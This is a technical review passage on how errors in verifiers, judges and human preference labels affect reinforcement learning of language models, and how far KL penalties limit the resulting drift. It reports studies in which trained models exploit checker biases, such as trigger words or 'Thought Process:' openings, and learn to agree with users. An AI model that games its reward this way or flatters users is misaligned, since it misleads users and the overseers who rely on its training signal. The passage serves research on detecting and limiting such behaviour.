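Errors can also enter after the reward model stage, in the reward the policy receives for each answer. Most recent research on these errors uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. A program or another model checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because researchers know which answers are right, they can deliberately add errors to the rewards and measure how far the trained model's answers depart from the correct ones.

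Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of checker errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can exploit a systematic error when the checker wrongly rewards a property that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if a checker accepts any answer containing a certain word, the policy can learn to use that word everywhere. If the answer key is wrong for just one question, the policy can't learn a general habit from it that earns extra reward on other questions.

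### What the theory predicts

Suppose that an error reverses all the rewards in a group of answers to one prompt, with probability p. An answer's advantage is its reward after GRPO's normalisation. Reversing every reward changes the sign of every advantage A but not its size. The average advantage is therefore (1 − p)A − pA, or

(1 − 2p) · A

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that when a fraction p of groups have their update reversed, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so it keeps its direction as long as p is below 0.5. At p = 0.2 it keeps 60% of its size, as a small reward gap does when a fifth of the labels flip. GRPO's normalisation cancels the shrinkage of a frozen reward model's gaps but not the shrinkage of the expected update, because every group's update already has its full size and the update points the wrong way in a fifth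 of the groups.

The result needs three conditions besides p < 0.5. All rewards in a group must flip together, there must be no fixed penalty for badly formatted answers, and the algorithm must not clip its updates, which GRPO normally does to limit how much one step changes the policy. When errors affect answers individually, the average reward still shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p, but the average advantage may not, because the algorithm normalises rewards after the errors occur. For example, eight correct answers to one prompt normally produce no update, because they all get the same reward. If one of them wrongly gets a 0, its advantage is −2.65, and the update makes that correct answer less likely. A whole-group flip would give all eight a 0 and still produce no update.

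Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, allow wrong acceptances and wrong rejections to occur at different rates. They define J as the probability that the checker accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect checker has J = 1, a coin flip has J = 0, and symmetric errors give J = 1 − 2p. In their model of GRPO, the share w of wrong answers changes at the rate

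dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy gives both right and wrong answers, so J alone sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a smaller J only makes this slower. If J is zero, the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

This derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, a later part of the same analysis shows that with a KL penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so longer training may not make up for the noise. This supports the argument that noise and a KL penalty together limit how far a policy moves, but in this case they limit how much it improves.

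Using J also assumes that the checker accepts all wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose it accepts 80% of right answers, 30% of wrong answers that agree with the user and 10% of other wrong answers. J is positive whatever the mix of wrong answers, and the policy will learn to answer correctly where it can. But on a question where the policy never finds the right answer, the checker accepts answers that agree with the user three times as often as those that don't, so training will push the policy toward agreement.

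Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate noise from bias for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. If each reward contains an independent random error that averages zero, the estimated gradient is still correct on average. The errors add variance, and the limit that Timor and colleagues prove on this added variance falls in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of sampled attempts. If the reward also contains a bias, the expected squared error of the gradient is

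V/K + ‖∇B‖²

where V is the variance from a single attempt and B is the average bias in the rewards of the policy's own answers. As in the formula of Frankel and colleagues for labels from an AI judge, more sampling shrinks only the first term.

If a policy agrees with the user in a share q of its answers and gets a bonus b each time, B is bq. The gradient of B with respect to the log-odds of agreeing is b · q(1 − q), which is 0.018 at the start of the running example. Adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward adds a typical error of 0.3/√K to the gradient estimated from K sampled answers. This error is as large as the gradient of B with about 280 answers, and a tenth as large with 28,000.

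### Random errors

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. They reversed the results for whole groups of programs at random and drew new errors each time a problem reappeared, so the policy had no pattern to learn. Training without these errors raised the average validation reward from 0.487 to 0.890.

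The average stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training with up to 20% of groups reversed. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2 points lower at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

Errors in single programs seemed to do more damage than errors in whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best validation reward averaged 0.891 with whole-group errors and 0.864 with single-program errors, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The single-program figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The judges' errors may have followed patterns, but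 it is unclear from these single runs how much of the lower reward came from patterns and how much from a higher error rate.

Models vary widely in how well they tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Training without clipping may explain part of the larger losses, since restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

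Experiments on Qwen models may also understate the harm from noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a result in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards improved its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, although J was zero. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark's questions before.

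### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that this kind of training tolerates noise. Shao and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy was within 5% of the accuracy from clean training. Zhu and Kang checked those keys and had to remove 16.4% of the problems, mostly because the "wrong" answer was correct but written differently, or because the problem had several valid answers.

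They removed these problems and trained on the remaining 12,769, whose keys were wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy was 9 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, 10 points lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. The accuracy loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

The result at 100% is weak evidence about the effect of moderate noise. When every key is wrong, the checker rejects all right answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. Even so, the model did better than before training, and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The 1.5-point loss with 10% of keys wrong is closer to the small losses Plesner and colleagues measured.

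Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors. They corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the original set were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

In another test, where half of the mathematics answer keys were wrong, five proposed improvements to GRPO did no better than plain GRPO, which scored more than 3 points below clean training on MATH-500. One of the five corrects the rewards for a known error rate, much as Chowdhury and colleagues corrected the loss for preference labels. Such corrections assume that errors are independent of the question, but the errors in this test were not. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction failed even with the true error rates.

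Researchers disagree about whether the model could learn the pattern in these errors. Zhu and Kang argue that it did. They report a 149% higher average reward on the noisy data, and explain the loss of accuracy as a loop in which the model earns reward for mistakes it was already inclined to make. Gupta and Joshi instead class these as errors that the policy cannot exploit, since no single trick earns the reward across questions. The higher reward suggests that the line between exploitable and unexploitable errors is less sharp than their classification implies, because a model can earn reward from errors that match its own tendencies without learning a general trick.

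### When the policy can exploit the error

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But they note that systematic errors, such as rater bias, do not always grow in training. Those that the policy cannot turn into reward behave much like noise. In a coding example that they cite, weak unit tests accepted some incorrect programs. This inflated the training reward, but accuracy on other tests did not change, and the policy did not produce more of the wrongly accepted programs over 800 steps.

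Errors can do much more damage when the policy can reproduce what triggers them. Gupta and Joshi summarise controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a faulty checker accepted any answer containing a trigger word. When the trigger was "python", the share of problems the model solved on the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on the product of how often the model used the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. This resembles the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which training amplifies a feature only if it appears in the reference policy's answers and brings a higher reward.

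The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, probably because a correct answer always earned the full reward. A policy that could solve most problems therefore had little to gain from the trigger. This protection disappears when two answers are equally correct, because the policy can then use the trigger without losing any reward.

Similar failures occur without deliberate sabotage. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a language model judge tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, researchers gave judges eight biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit.

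### Which of a judge's errors a model inherits

A model might also learn an error only for the questions it trained on. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this in 814 training runs with a Qwen and a Llama model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions and could reply "I don't know". A grader gave 1 to answers it accepted and 0 to those it rejected, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Each run used GRPO with 750 training questions and a KL coefficient of 0.2, and the trained model was then tested on about 750 other questions.

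They divided each kind of error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means the model made the error only on the training questions, and 1 means the error carried over in full to the new ones.

| Error in the grader | Could the model see a pattern? | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers | No | 0.01 |
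| Rejects right answers on a random half of the questions of every type | No | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | Little | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | Yes, in the answer | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on certain types of question | Yes, in the question | 0.77–0.87 |

The arbitrary errors in the first row stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise them. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance. Fixed arbitrary errors can therefore have a large effect on the training questions without producing a habit that carries over to new ones. A preference for long answers, by contrast, carried over to new questions in all eight runs.

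The largest patterned effect was on questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Language models acting as judges were unsure about these capitals, and Yue and Vance had made the judges strict, accepting only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The training set contained only twelve former-state capitals that the Llama model answered correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of them. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the 187 former-state capital questions it had answered correctly in a separate test, but it still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

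To check that the twelve verdicts caused this, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only those twelve by hand:

| Known former-state capitals rejected in training | Llama refuses in the test | Qwen refuses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| All 12 | 97% | 76% |

The refusals that occur even when the grader rejects none of the twelve come from its general strictness. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the Llama model refused 5% of the time when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% of the time when it rejected them all.

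Training also amplified differences in how often judges rejected correct answers on different topics. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The gap grew from 38 to 84 percentage points despite the KL penalty.

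Combining judges did not help. Models trained on a majority vote of five judges still lost 85–95% of the former-state capitals they had previously gotten right, because the judges shared doubts about those answers. Coste and colleagues' combined reward models have the same limit, since they help only where the individual models disagree.

Errors without a pattern also caused harm. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because it listed too few acceptable wordings. These rejections occurred across all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. Four of six Qwen runs ended with a model that answered "I don't know" to everything.

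### A test with equal numbers of errors

Random and patterned errors are easier to compare when there are equal numbers of each. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. The usual reward adds up the criteria that an answer meets. The paper's alternative treats the criteria like exam questions of varying difficulty and infers the answer's overall quality from which ones the judge marks as met.

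They corrupted the verdicts in eight ways, each with the same expected number of flips, and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched the clean ones. A similarity of 100% means that the errors did not change the direction of the update. They then compared the similarity under their method with the similarity under a simple count of criteria met:

| How the errors fall | Difference in similarity, their method minus simple count |
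|---|---|
| Both directions, on 30% of the criteria | +5.1 points |
| Both directions, on all criteria | −0.8 points |
| Too lenient, on all criteria | +0.7 points |
| Too lenient toward longer answers | −1.2 points |

Errors that favour longer answers are the closest to rater bias, and with these errors the new method did worse in all 19 tested combinations of dataset, model and group size. One plausible reason is that the method looks for quality that all the criteria share. If the judge is lenient toward long answers on every criterion, length looks like quality. The method can discount errors confined to a few criteria because they conflict with the other verdicts.

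The published differences are between two scoring methods under the same errors, so they do not establish whether patterned errors do more harm than random ones. Yazdani and colleagues also did not train a policy on the corrupted verdicts. A single comparison of update directions cannot show whether a policy would learn to write longer answers and so trigger more of the errors.

### From checkable tasks to human preferences

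The distinction between noise and bias should also apply to human preference labels, because the argument of Timor and colleagues applies to any reward. The findings on transfer probably apply too. Agreement, length and a confident tone are all visible in the prompt or the answer, and a model can produce them for almost any question. A rater bias toward these features is therefore more like the preference for long answers, which spread to new questions, than the arbitrary errors, which did not. By Gupta and Joshi's definition, the policy can exploit such a bias.

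The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. In the experiments by Yue and Vance, "I don't know" earned a fixed reward of 0.5, which created a threshold where answering earned more on average only if the grader accepted more than half of the answers. When the grader rejected 80% of the right answers on a type of question, refusals on new questions of that type rose by 39 percentage points, but when it rejected 50%, they rose by only 10. A rater who chooses agreement 55 times in 100 is much less biased than a judge who rejects eleven answers in twelve, and ordinary preference training has no fixed reward for refusing. The effect of a rater's bias there depends on how the reward gap compares with β and with differences in quality.

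Plesner and colleagues tested fresh noise, but slips in human labels usually become frozen noise, so their result at 20% does not measure how well preference training tolerates a flip rate of 0.2. J also has no clear meaning when two answers are equally good, because neither is wrong.

There is little direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi leave out learned preference models except where they help explain checkers' errors. They mention one result from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which noise that depended on features of the options significantly harmed, in some settings, a method designed to resist noise. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most use mathematical tasks. Yue and Vance did not test open-ended writing. They tried one task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so they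 could not tell whether a blind spot would spread there.

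## How much movement a KL penalty allows

The argument for a cap also relies on the KL penalty keeping the trained model close to the reference policy. A small KL divergence guarantees that behaviour has changed little, but ordinary training produces divergences too large for this guarantee to hold.

### What a KL value guarantees

Let K be the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats per answer. The share of answers with any given feature can then change by at most

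√(K/2)

This limit, known as Pinsker's inequality, holds for every feature and every reward model, so it covers biases nobody has thought to look for. At 0.02 nats, no feature's frequency can change by more than 10 percentage points. The limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it allows any change.

For a quantity that varies by degree, such as an answer's length, the average can move by at most

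σ√(2K)

provided the quantity has light tails under the reference policy. Here that means extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If answer lengths are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 50 words, 2 nats allow the average to move by up to 100 words, and doubling that takes 8 nats.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies both inequalities to rewards and points out that no training algorithm can exceed the limit set by the second. With somewhat heavier tails, the limit gains an extra term proportional to K. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof of the light-tailed limit. For any function f, the policy's average of f is at most K plus the log of the reference policy's average of exp(f). If f is t times the difference between a quantity and its reference average,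 light tails keep that log to at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t limits the movement to K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimizes this gives σ√(2K). A yes/no feature scored as 1 or 0 meets the light-tail condition with σ = 1/2, which gives a limit of √(K/2).

A developer would have to keep K below 0.005 nats to guarantee that no feature shifts by more than 5 points. Even very mild selection, such as picking the better of two answers, exceeds that limit. The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 0.19 nats for n = 2.

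### The cost of a feature in nats

Pinsker's inequality ignores how common the feature was to begin with. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* contains the exact cost for a yes/no feature. Raising its share from p to q takes at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

nats. When q reaches 100%, this becomes −ln p, so there is a ceiling on the cost of making a feature universal.

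| Share at the start | Nats to reach 45% | Nats to reach 90% | Nats to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1.39 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 2.42 | 5.89 | 6.91 |

In the running example, agreement starts at 10%, so the KL divergence between a policy that agrees with every user and the reference policy can be as low as 2.30 nats. A larger KL divergence is consistent with universal agreement but does not show that it has occurred.

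A policy reaches the minimum KL divergence by changing only how often it agrees. The divergence is the sum of two parts, one from the change in the shares of agreeing and non-agreeing answers and the other from changes in relative probabilities within each group. If training multiplies every agreeing answer's probability by one factor and every other answer's by another, the relative probabilities within each group stay the same and the second part is zero. The optimal policy has this form when agreement earns a fixed bonus and nothing else affects the reward.

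Real policies usually diverge from the reference policy by more than the minimum, because they also change in other ways. A network may even be unable to make the smallest change that would suffice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* includes a toy model that writes three tokens and earns a reward if the first and last match. The reference policy succeeds 35% of the time, so perfect success should be possible with a divergence of 1.05 nats. But the trained model chooses its last token based only on the one before, so it cannot match the first token in general. With a very weak penalty, it learned to produce a single sequence of three identical tokens 99.6% of the time, which requires a divergence of at least 1.7 nats. In practice, a policy with a measured divergence of 2.30 nats will probably fall short of complete agreement.

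The KL divergences for separate features add up when the features are independent in both the reference policy and the trained one. Suppose agreement, a confident tone and unusual length each appear in 10% of the reference policy's answers, independently of one another. Raising all three to 45% takes 1.22 nats, which could instead raise agreement alone to 76%. Putting all three in every answer takes 6.91 nats, because only one reference answer in 1,000 has them all. If the same 10% of reference answers have all three features, this takes only 2.30 nats. A policy can therefore learn several rater biases with less KL divergence when the favoured features tend to occur together.

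### Per answer, per token and per prompt

These KL figures are for whole answers, but researchers often report KL divergence per token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the fact that the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Over a 200-token answer, 2.30 nats averages about 0.012 nats per token, which a developer watching a chart of per-token KL could easily mistake for no movement. The divergence can also be uneven. If the first few words of an answer determine whether it agrees, nearly all of the divergence can occur there, and the model can write the rest much as before.

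By contrast, Kruzhilov measured very large values after DPO, from 0.54 to 0.83 nats per token, or 108 to 166 nats for a 200-token answer.

Coste and colleagues report KL for runs that optimize learned preference rewards. Their strongest best-of-n selection chose from 12,500 answers per prompt, which gives a KL of about 8.4 nats per answer. That is enough KL to put a feature in every answer if at least one answer in 4,600 had it before selection. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, but some went further. They calculated KL differently for PPO, so the PPO and best-of-n figures are not directly comparable.

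Mroueh shows that the formula gives an upper limit on how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy, which best-of-n reaches when no two answers tie. In the running example, all agreeing answers tie, so best-of-16 is 1.42 nats from the reference policy, less than the 1.84 that the formula gives.

Developers usually average KL over prompts as well, which can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose users state an opinion in a tenth of prompts, and training makes the model always agree with them. The KL is 2.30 nats on those prompts and zero on the others, so the average is 0.23 nats.

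### A price or a limit

A developer can restrain the policy by fixing the coefficient β or by fixing a KL budget. With a fixed β, the policy keeps moving as long as another nat of KL divergence adds more than β to the reward, whereas a budget caps the divergence however much more reward is available. Mroueh notes that the optimal policy is the same exponential tilt in both cases. With a budget, β takes whatever value makes the divergence equal to the limit.

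The difference matters when the developer does not know how biased the raters are. At β = 0.1, a 55-to-45 lean moves the running example by 0.41 nats and raises agreement to 45%. If the raters leaned 60 to 40, the same coefficient would allow 1.6 nats of movement and agreement would reach 86%. A budget of 0.41 nats would cap agreement at 45% in either case.

The effect of β also depends on how common the feature is in the reference policy's answers. With the example's bonus of 0.2, agreement reaches 90% at a β of about 0.091 if half of those answers already agree, 0.046 if a tenth do and 0.030 if one in 100 do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests that developers think in terms of a target share of answers with the feature instead of β. This is easy for a feature they want, but they cannot set a target for a bias they do not know about.

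Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the optimal policy's gain in reward equals β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the trained policy to the reference policy and the other in reverse. Since neither can be negative, the gain is always at least as large as the penalty. In the running example at β = 0.1, agreeing more often raises the reward by 0.07 and the penalty by 0.04.

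They also derive an estimate of how far a given β will let the optimal policy move, using only scored answers from the reference policy:

K = (average reward + expected gain) / β − ln Z

where Z is again the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. Fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more. A developer could therefore convert a price into an approximate distance before training.

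The optimal policy can diverge very far from the reference policy. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the divergence is σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1, this is 0.5 nats at β = 1, 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 5,000 nats at β = 0.01. The larger figures are not predictions, because real rewards do not stay normal that far into the tail and training usually stops much sooner, but they show that a typical coefficient does little to limit the total divergence. Label noise that cut σ to 0.6 would reduce the divergence at β = 0.1 from 50 nats to 18, which is still almost eight times what universal agreement requires.

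Budgets are safer only if they are small, and there are good reasons to make them large. According to Aouad and colleagues, the best budget grows like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts, and no overlap between the prompts' answers, that is about 5.7 nats. The formula describes growth, not an exact value, but a budget of that size would be more than twice what universal agreement requires. A small budget may also have a drawback. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers DPO and similar methods, reports that models with a smaller KL budget extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

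### Coefficients in current practice

Experiments that train on preferences or graders' verdicts mostly use KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.2. *RLBFF* (2025) used 0.01, and Yue and Vance (2026) used 0.2. In the running example, agreement would reach over 99.99% at 0.01 and 23% at 0.2.

With a quarter of the labels wrong and a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to stop the true reward from falling late in training, and that coefficient significantly lowered the final quality. When they combined several reward models conservatively, 0.01 was enough. A developer who did the same would reduce the penalty on a given amount of movement by a factor of 20, including movement toward a bias that all the reward models shared.

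Some recent work drops the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites two papers from 2025 that advocate this for long chains of reasoning, where they consider the penalty unnecessarily conservative. One of them introduced DAPO, a widely used recipe for tasks with checkable answers. The version of GRPO used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released the same year, kept the penalty. The case for dropping it depends on rewards that a program can verify, so it does not apply to a reward model trained on raters' choices, which has errors the policy can exploit.

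However, the two kinds of training can overlap. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, describes reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that combined checks on mathematics, code and instruction-following with two judges of general quality. The KL divergence grew gradually over the run, so any bias in the quality judges could have shifted the model further as training went on.

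Researchers have also dropped the penalty when training on learned preference rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, treated its scores as the true reward, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the learned reward and the true one, so the remaining reinforcement learning runs set the penalty to zero. PPO still limited how far each update in those runs could move from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting point but does not cap it.

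### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty can protect an answer's true utility when the reward contains errors. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Whether the penalty protects V depends on how often extremely large errors occur.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the share of the reference policy's answers with a reward error above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in 1,000, and otherwise matches the reference policy, raises its average reward by at least 1 with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million, one time in a million, it gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. With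 even larger errors, a policy can make the same gain with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

With an exponential tail, where the share of answers scoring above t is e^(−t), the same shift takes about 1 nat of KL divergence at either threshold. Fewer answers are needed at the higher threshold because they score higher, but they are so rare that making them more common uses up all the KL divergence this saves.

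Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true utility has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so these policies are hardly more useful than the reference policy. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stronger KL penalty does not help, because the policies' divergence is so small that they incur almost no penalty. But other policies can also score highly, and whether training finds these ones depends on how it proceeds. Bounding the reward prevents the problem.

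The result for light tails is much more favourable. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β falls, even though errors waste some of the optimisation.

Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and errors are large for answers of middling quality and zero for all others. Selecting for higher and higher scores then picks middling answers, because only their errors are large enough to produce the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some dependence between error and quality explains why earlier experiments found that true reward fell under strong optimisation, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

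To check the tails, they tested two public reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were too, but the larger model's results on random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored as highly as possible. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. A heavier tail is still possible, because the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Utility and error could also both have heavy tails even if the reward has a light one, though they consider this unlikely.

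### Why rater bias needs no heavy tail

The agreement bonus in the running example is either 0 or 0.2. Because it is bounded, it has no tail and can never produce catastrophic Goodhart. Even a policy that always agrees earns only 0.18 more reward than the reference policy.

Agreement still becomes universal if β is low enough. Heavy-tailed errors cause harm by giving a few answers enormous scores, whereas a rater bias slightly raises the score of every answer with the favoured feature. Those answers are already common, so the policy can shift toward them with a KL divergence of a couple of nats. A developer checking for outliers might notice a score of 1,000 but would not notice a bonus of 0.2.

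The share of answers that agree with the user can approach 100% even when the favourable theorem for light tails applies. If quality is normally distributed and independent of whether an answer agrees with the user, and the error is the bonus for agreeing, all of the theorem's conditions hold. As β falls, average quality then rises without limit, while the share of agreeing answers approaches 100%. The KL penalty has protected quality, as Kwa and colleagues define it, without limiting the bias. When the user is mistaken, agreeing makes the answer worse, so the error is no longer independent of quality and the protection for quality is lost too.

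## Why a KL penalty does not separate quality from bias

A developer who finds agreement rising along with quality can strengthen the KL penalty, which makes both increases smaller. This improves the balance only if the increase in agreement shrinks by a larger proportion than the increase in quality. In the simplest model, both shrink by the same proportion.

### Two features in one reward

Suppose the reward for an answer is

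r = q + c · b

where q is the answer's quality, b is the strength of a favoured feature such as agreement, and c is the size of the raters' lean toward that feature. Under the reference policy, q and b are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 and variances σ_q² and σ_b².

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), which is exp(q/β) times exp(cb/β). The first factor affects only quality and the second only the feature. The new density of q is therefore proportional to

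exp(−q²/(2σ_q²) + q/β)

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with the same variance as before and a mean of σ_q²/β. The same steps for b give a mean of cσ_b²/β. Dividing the feature's shift by the quality shift leaves

cσ_b² / σ_q²

which does not contain β. If label noise multiplies the whole reward by 0.6, both shifts fall to 60% of their size and the ratio again stays the same. In the table, both variances are 1 and c is 0.2.

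| KL coefficient β | Shift in quality | Shift in the feature | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.08 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.8 | 8.32 |

The ratio is also constant when quality and the feature are correlated and jointly normal, because each then shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. But the correlation changes the ratio's value. If the correlation is 0.3 and the raters have no bias, the feature still moves by 0.3 for each unit of quality.

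Suppose each unit of the feature does a fixed amount of harm, h. The net benefit of training is then (σ_q² − h·cσ_b²)/β. Changing β doesn't change the sign of this benefit, so a stronger penalty makes a harmful run less harmful but cannot make it beneficial. If harm instead grows faster than the shift, because users tolerate a little extra agreement but not a lot, some intermediate β is best, although the ratio of bias to quality is still the same at every β.

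A KL penalty cannot separate quality from bias because it compares answers only by their probability under the reference policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their relative odds after training depend only on the learned reward. If that reward is higher for the worse output, the trained model will produce it more often than the better one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that, in training with automatic checkers, the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change.

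### When the balance does change

Real features have limits. For example, neither accuracy nor the rate of agreement can exceed 100%. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct, and correct answers earn 2 more reward than wrong ones. Suppose also that agreement starts at 10% and earns the running example's bonus of 0.2, independently of correctness.

| KL coefficient β | Correct answers (from 50%) | Agreeing answers (from 10%) |
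|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 11% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 14% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 45% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 86% |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 adds about 2 points of correctness and 31 points of agreement. A stronger penalty clearly improves the balance here, because correctness nearly reaches its maximum before agreement rises much. Label noise also helps, since at β = 0.1 a flip rate of 0.2 cuts agreement from 45% to 27% and almost every answer is still correct.

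This case is the most favorable to the argument that noisy labels and a KL penalty limit bias. It requires correct answers to be common from the start and raters to clearly prefer them. It also works best at a β well above the 0.01 to 0.1 that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical.

The penalty has the opposite effect when good answers are rare. Suppose only 1% of the reference policy's answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward 1 higher than wrong ones. At β = 0.1, training raises correctness to 99.6% and agreement to 45%. At β = 1, correctness reaches only 2.7%, while agreement reaches 12%. The stronger penalty removes nearly all of the improvement in correctness, and agreement rises by slightly more percentage points than correctness.

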